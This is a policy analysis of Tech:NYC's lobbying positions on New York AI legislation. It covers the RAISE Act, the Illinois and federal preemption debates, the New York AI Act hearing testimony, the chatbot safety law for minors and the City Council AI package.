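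The sponsors did not dispute that one national law would be better. Bores told Transformer that the best version would be federal but that "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes said Congress couldn't "legislate its way out of a paper bag". Samuels had told WRVO that she preferred a national standard, so she and the sponsors disagreed mostly about how much a state should do while it waits for one.

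### Illinois and Washington

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described the law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Other lawyers concluded nearly the opposite. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) said three states were using the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) said that together they had created "essentially a national framework". Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

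The terms of Illinois's SB 315 suggest a common template more than a patchwork. The bill uses the same $500 million revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as California and New York. It follows New York in setting a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so two of the points that Gounardes and Bores won in December have started to spread. It follows California in protecting whistleblowers, which New York's law does not do.

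But Illinois also added a yearly independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. New York's legislature had dropped the same duty before the June vote, and the investors' letter had opposed it most strongly. Aligning New York with California did not stop a third state from requiring more. The audit adds a cost but doesn't conflict with the other two laws, so companies can still comply with all three.

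There are also still few such laws. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills in five leading states, listed new laws on AI developers from only Illinois, New York and Virginia as of 3 August. The Virginia measure was about independent verification organizations.

New York's rules may move away from California's. When the new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Tech:NYC had called the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 extremely burdensome. The final law lets the office write rules to carry out the law's provisions and consider extra reporting requirements, so requiring a kill switch would probably take new legislation.

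Congress could end the dispute by overriding state AI laws, known as preemption. Trump's executive order told federal agencies to challenge those laws but did not itself override them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* set out the likely arguments against New York's law. One is that compulsory safety disclosures violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Another is that the law would interfere with interstate commerce by in effect dictating how companies manage their models everywhere. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

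In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had still not settled on a national standard that December. Smith thought the Democrats' midterm victory could bring one but would not end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

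Meanwhile, New York is preparing to enforce its law. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and the new office has opened registration, which large developers must complete by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the federal government sets its own rules for reporting incidents, the office can let developers follow those instead, provided they are at least as strict. California's law has the same provision. On incident reporting, then, both states have already planned for the national standard that Samuels and the sponsors say they want.

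### How much influence did Tech:NYC have?

Tech:NYC had asked for roughly what Hochul proposed, and it had access to her. According to *The American Prospect*, a Tech:NYC representative told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the RAISE Act to be more like California's law. The *Prospect* also reported that the group had recently held a fundraiser for the governor. Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act was not specific enough resembled Tech:NYC's objection to the vague wording of SB 1047.

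Lapowsky's anonymous sources, however, said that Hochul's proposal went beyond what Tech:NYC had been pushing for, and that the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Lapowsky did not specify which language, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources thought the proposal weakened the bill, so they had a reason to present it as extreme. But their claims are compatible with the group's public position, since Tech:NYC could have wanted a bill closer to California's that kept some of New York's language.

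The American Innovators Network, another opponent of the RAISE Act, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, on top of its advertising, Transformer found. One contract covered online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network's Google ads against the bill appeared more than 6 million times. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought one of his bills two years earlier.

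Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. That figure is its total funding, not its spending on this bill. It campaigned against the RAISE Act for three months and donated to Hochul's reelection effort, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In the week of her proposal, it also began running ads against Bores, then a candidate for Congress, that said the act would create a "chaotic patchwork". One of Lapowsky's sources guessed, from a "gut reaction", that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

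Hochul's campaign also received $250,000 from the other side, through a fundraiser that Bores held. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. Some of *The American Prospect*'s sources suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much as possible from both sides.

Tech:NYC came closer to getting what it asked for than NetChoice or Chamber of Progress, which had wanted a veto. That is weak evidence that Tech:NYC caused the outcome, because AI companies and startups were asking for the same thing. Hochul also had her own reasons to use SB 53 as a model. It was already law in California, where most leading developers are based, and she could present New York's version as part of a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind, as she did in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*.

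## What has Tech:NYC said about other New York AI bills?

Tech:NYC opposed the New York AI Act, a bill on discrimination by AI systems that is much closer than the RAISE Act to the risk-based regulation the group says it prefers. The AI measures it has supported have mostly required little of its members. It is not known to have taken a position on New York's 2026 law on chatbots for minors, and its view of the AI bills before the New York City Council is unclear.

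### The New York AI Act

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblywoman Michaelle Solages sponsored the New York AI Act. It covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. These systems can discriminate without anyone intending it. The New York State Senate's *Public Hearing* notice gives the example of mortgage software that uses a property's location or an applicant's name, both of which correlate with demographics.

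The privacy group EPIC (2026), which testified for the bill, said that companies would have to tell people before using AI in such a decision and let them opt out or appeal. Companies that build or use the systems would also need regular independent audits. This is close to what Tech:NYC called for in 2024. A tool that recommends medical treatments could fall under the bill, while the group's example of a chatbot for sweater returns probably would not.

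Gonzalez held a hearing on the bill on 15 January 2026. Alex Spyropoulos, Tech:NYC's senior director of policy and government relations, spoke for the group on a panel with three other industry organizations. Gonzalez (2026) describes their testimony in detail in *Hearing Report*. She sponsored the bill and had argued with the witnesses herself, so her remarks about which of them failed to answer a question deserve some caution.

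Spyropoulos accepted the goal of preventing discrimination by AI but opposed most of the bill's methods. He argued that there was no established profession of qualified AI auditors and no agreed standard for them to apply, so companies would feel pressure to hire auditors who gave favorable results, defeating the purpose. He also expected the cost to push out smaller companies and widen the gap between large and small developers.

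Some auditors already exist, since New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits, and a later panel at the same hearing included people who do this work. But that doesn't show that there are enough of them or that their standards are good. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, told the senators that no professional body certifies AI auditors. The shortage also matters more here than it did for the RAISE Act, whose early drafts required audits only of a handful of very large developers. It is a good reason to phase the audits in, as Illinois did for frontier developers, but a weaker reason to drop them.

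Spyropoulos also objected to making companies file a report after every "substantial change" to a system, calling the term vague and warning of a "compliance treadmill". This is a real problem for constantly updated software, though lawmakers could fix it with a better definition. They would still need to require reports after some changes, because otherwise a company could pass an audit and then change the system.

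He also criticized the requirement to notify people five days before a decision. He thought people would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them, and that having a human review every appeal would cost small businesses too much. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, added that the notices, opt-outs and appeals would disrupt hiring and could cause applicants to miss out on jobs.

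Finally, Spyropoulos opposed letting individuals sue, particularly with a rebuttable presumption of liability, under which a court would hold the company responsible unless it could prove otherwise. He compared this to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies for mishandling data such as fingerprints and face scans. He warned that small organizations would stop using AI to avoid lawsuits. The Partnership for New York City, a business group that testified on a later panel, feared that the presumption would push companies to settle before anyone had established what the law required.

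One argument for the presumption is that a rejected job applicant can't see how the software ranked other people, while the company can. But the presumption puts a heavy burden on a small company that bought a product in good faith, and the RAISE Act had no similar provision.

Tech:NYC's warnings about small companies apply much more to the New York AI Act than to the RAISE Act. Under the New York AI Act, a startup that sold hiring software could have had duties without training a large model. Laws that regulate AI by its use tend to cover small companies, because small companies are also involved in high-risk uses.

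### What Tech:NYC proposed instead

Spyropoulos argued that New York already had strong laws against discrimination. He proposed that the attorney general's office review them for gaps and recommend specific wording to fill any it found. He also wanted the state to pay for "fair AI testing" by the office's consumer protection division, modeled on the secret shoppers that nonprofits use to detect housing discrimination.

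In housing, an organization sends two testers who are alike except for, say, their race to ask about the same apartment, and compares how the landlord treats them. The attorney general could similarly send matched applications to an employer or a lender. Companies would not be able to choose lenient auditors, and investigators would not need access to the software. The method would work less well for systems that outsiders can't easily test with a made-up case, such as an insurer's fraud detection. It would also find discrimination only after a company had started using the system.

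Gonzalez asked how either proposal would have prevented the cases she listed, including bias in mortgage underwriting and a Meta advertising algorithm that she said had steered Black users toward lower-quality for-profit colleges. Spyropoulos answered that the attorney general might already have the power to investigate such practices. Senator Gustavo Rivera then asked whether companies had successfully argued in court that existing discrimination law did not apply to AI tools. Spyropoulos said he could not speak to specific cases. Rivera saw this uncertainty as a reason for lawmakers to err on the side of protecting people.

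Rivera's question addressed the weakest part of Tech:NYC's case. If nobody knows what the existing laws cover, the group can't be confident that they are enough. Spyropoulos wanted a review that might have answered the question, but the group was opposing the bill before anyone had done one.

Even if existing law applies, people may not be able to use it. Applicants who don't know that software made the decision have little reason to suspect it of discriminating, and a ban on discrimination doesn't give them that information. The bill's notices and audits were meant to provide it. The attorney general's tests would provide some of it, but only for the systems the office chose to examine.

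Senator Michelle Hinchey asked whether the state should invest in the auditors and regulators that any approach would need. Spyropoulos pointed to more money for the attorney general and to a new state technology office that Governor Hochul had proposed. Gonzalez's report concluded that this did not resolve the question. Spyropoulos had at least partly answered it by naming people who could do the work, but the attorney general's staff would need much of the expertise he said private auditors lacked.

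Like Tech:NYC, the Business Software Alliance opposed outside audits and private lawsuits, but its witness, Meghan Pensyl, agreed with the bill's sponsors that companies using AI for high-risk purposes such as employment, housing and health care should have to assess its impact and manage the risks. In Gonzalez's account, none of Tech:NYC's proposals would have immediately imposed a new duty on companies, although the attorney general's review could have led to one.

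When lawmakers offered rules for high-risk uses, Tech:NYC proposed more work for the attorney general and did not name any rules that it would accept for companies. A group can favor risk-based regulation and still think this bill was badly designed, but Tech:NYC's preference for such regulation would be more convincing if it had named some.

Gounardes pressed the witnesses on whether any of them supported a tax on automation to help pay for the workers it displaces. Spyropoulos pointed to training programs and efforts to remove degree requirements from city and state hiring. Gounardes thought the panel's answers were inadequate for the scale of the problem.

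The New York AI Act did not pass in 2026. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* listed it among the proposals lawmakers left for future years.

### Did the industry contradict itself?

Hinchey accused the panel of contradicting itself. The witnesses had argued that the bill was unnecessary because the attorney general could already deal with AI discrimination under existing law. They had also argued that a patchwork of state rules was unworkable and that the country needed a national standard. Hinchey reasoned that if existing state law worked, there was no need for a federal one. She also asked how the attorney general could be expected to deal with the harm if state protections were unworkable.

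Gonzalez's report attributes the first argument to Tech:NYC and TechNet, another technology trade group, but the second to the witnesses collectively. It is still fair to put the charge to Tech:NYC, because a month earlier it had praised the final RAISE Act for reducing "patchwork policy", and Samuels had told WRVO that she preferred a national standard.

Someone can consistently think that general state laws are enough and that a patchwork of state AI laws would be unworkable, and so want Congress to prevent one. A general ban on discrimination applies to an employer whether it uses software or a human recruiter, so the employer does not need a separate compliance program for AI. If many states passed their own AI laws, a company would need to track each state's audits, notices and deadlines.

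However, if existing law already protects people from discrimination by AI, they don't need a federal standard for that purpose, and its main benefit would be to spare companies from differing state rules. Reducing companies' costs is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't show that people are safe.

Tech:NYC's own proposal is harder to reconcile with its dislike of a patchwork of state laws. Spyropoulos wanted the attorney general to find gaps in New York's laws and recommend wording to fill them. If the legislature filled those gaps, New York would have an AI rule that other states might not share. A narrow rule would cost companies less than the New York AI Act, but it would still add to the patchwork.

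### Measures that Tech:NYC supported

Tech:NYC has backed some rules on AI, including one for the city government. According to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bryan Lozano, Director of Tech:NYC Foundation*, Lozano told a City Council committee in October 2024 that Tech:NYC supported Intro 1024, a bill to give the public more insight into the AI tools that city agencies use. He recommended regulating these tools according to their risk and advised against banning any particular use. He also warned the city not to regulate so heavily that technology companies would stop working with it.

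The committee's chair, Jennifer Gutiérrez, asked what kinds of reporting companies would find excessive. Lozano had no formal framework ready and offered to consult Tech:NYC's members, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member inquires about tech company reporting thresholds* (2024). The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed the same bill and two others as then written because it thought they lacked clear requirements and covered too little, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (2024). In November 2025 the Council passed the GUARD Act, a package on agencies' use of AI. It included Intro 926, another bill from the hearing where Lozano spoke, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives* (2025).

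In a May 2025 statement on the state budget, Samuels praised a $90 million expansion of Empire AI that would let more institutions join (Tech:NYC, 2025). She also welcomed a change to the criminal law to cover sexual abuse images of children made with AI, calling it a "common-sense fix". That change is a clear example of regulating a harmful use of AI.

In January 2026, two days before Gonzalez's hearing, Samuels welcomed Hochul's plan for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), the office that Spyropoulos mentioned to Hinchey. In a statement published by Tech:NYC (2026), Samuels said the office would provide a "clear, consistent framework" for businesses and New Yorkers. She also supported Hochul's continued commitment to Empire AI and "Safe by Design" protections for children online.

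Intro 1024 was about city agencies, and Empire AI is a public investment that could help Tech:NYC's members by training researchers and attracting talent, so both were easy for a trade group to support. The child safety protections are a better test of whether the group would support regulating companies, since they would presumably impose requirements on them, but Samuels endorsed these protections only in general terms.

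She also welcomed Hochul's veto of the Health Information Privacy Act, a bill on health data rather than AI, on the day the governor signed the RAISE Act. In a statement (Tech:NYC, 2025), she said the bill would have raised costs and disrupted services that few people think of as health care. She supported broader privacy protections like those in other states, provided they did not create "unique burdens" for New York.

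### Chatbots for minors

Gonzalez had more success with another AI bill, S9051/A10379, which she sponsored with Bores. It bans chatbot features that are unsafe for users under 18. The Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June 2026, after the Senate passed it earlier that week, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

Hochul signed the bill on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse explained in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bans 12 categories of features and requires providers to check users' ages. Among other things, chatbots may not pretend to be human or encourage self-harm when talking to minors. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, and the state will set up a website for complaints, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from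 AI chatbots* (2026).

Neither Tech:NYC nor Samuels is known to have taken a position on this bill. The closest evidence is the May 2025 budget statement, in which Samuels thanked state leaders for listening to members' concerns about "over-regulation of AI companion systems". But she said that a year before the bill passed, and in January 2026 she praised child safety protections, so her earlier statements do not show what she thought of it.

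The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, did ask Hochul to veto the bill. In its July letter, which no other group signed, CCIA (2026) argued that the bill's definitions were vague enough to cover AI tutors and customer service chatbots, and that the bill conflicted with a state law on AI companions that had taken effect in November 2025.

### The City Council's AI package

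In September 2026, City Council Speaker Julie Menin announced a package of bills that would go well beyond the final RAISE Act. Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that AI systems sold in the city would have to pass outside validation and include a kill switch. The city would pay whistleblowers who reported violations, and New Yorkers could sue AI companies for harm caused by a system whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Menin said that she did not want to stifle innovation and that sensible rules would increase people's trust in AI.

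The full Council heard the bills on 5 October. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Google and Meta, both members of Tech:NYC, were due to send their own representatives, as were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026).

It is unclear whether Tech:NYC took a position on the package. The group had already objected to kill switches, mandatory audits and private lawsuits in other bills, so it would be surprising if the group supported it as written.

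The US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, did object to the bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the Chamber said the city should regulate only clearly defined high-risk uses, and asked the Council to consider whether it needed the bills now that the state had the RAISE Act. The bills were still pending when the Chamber published this testimony on 26 October.
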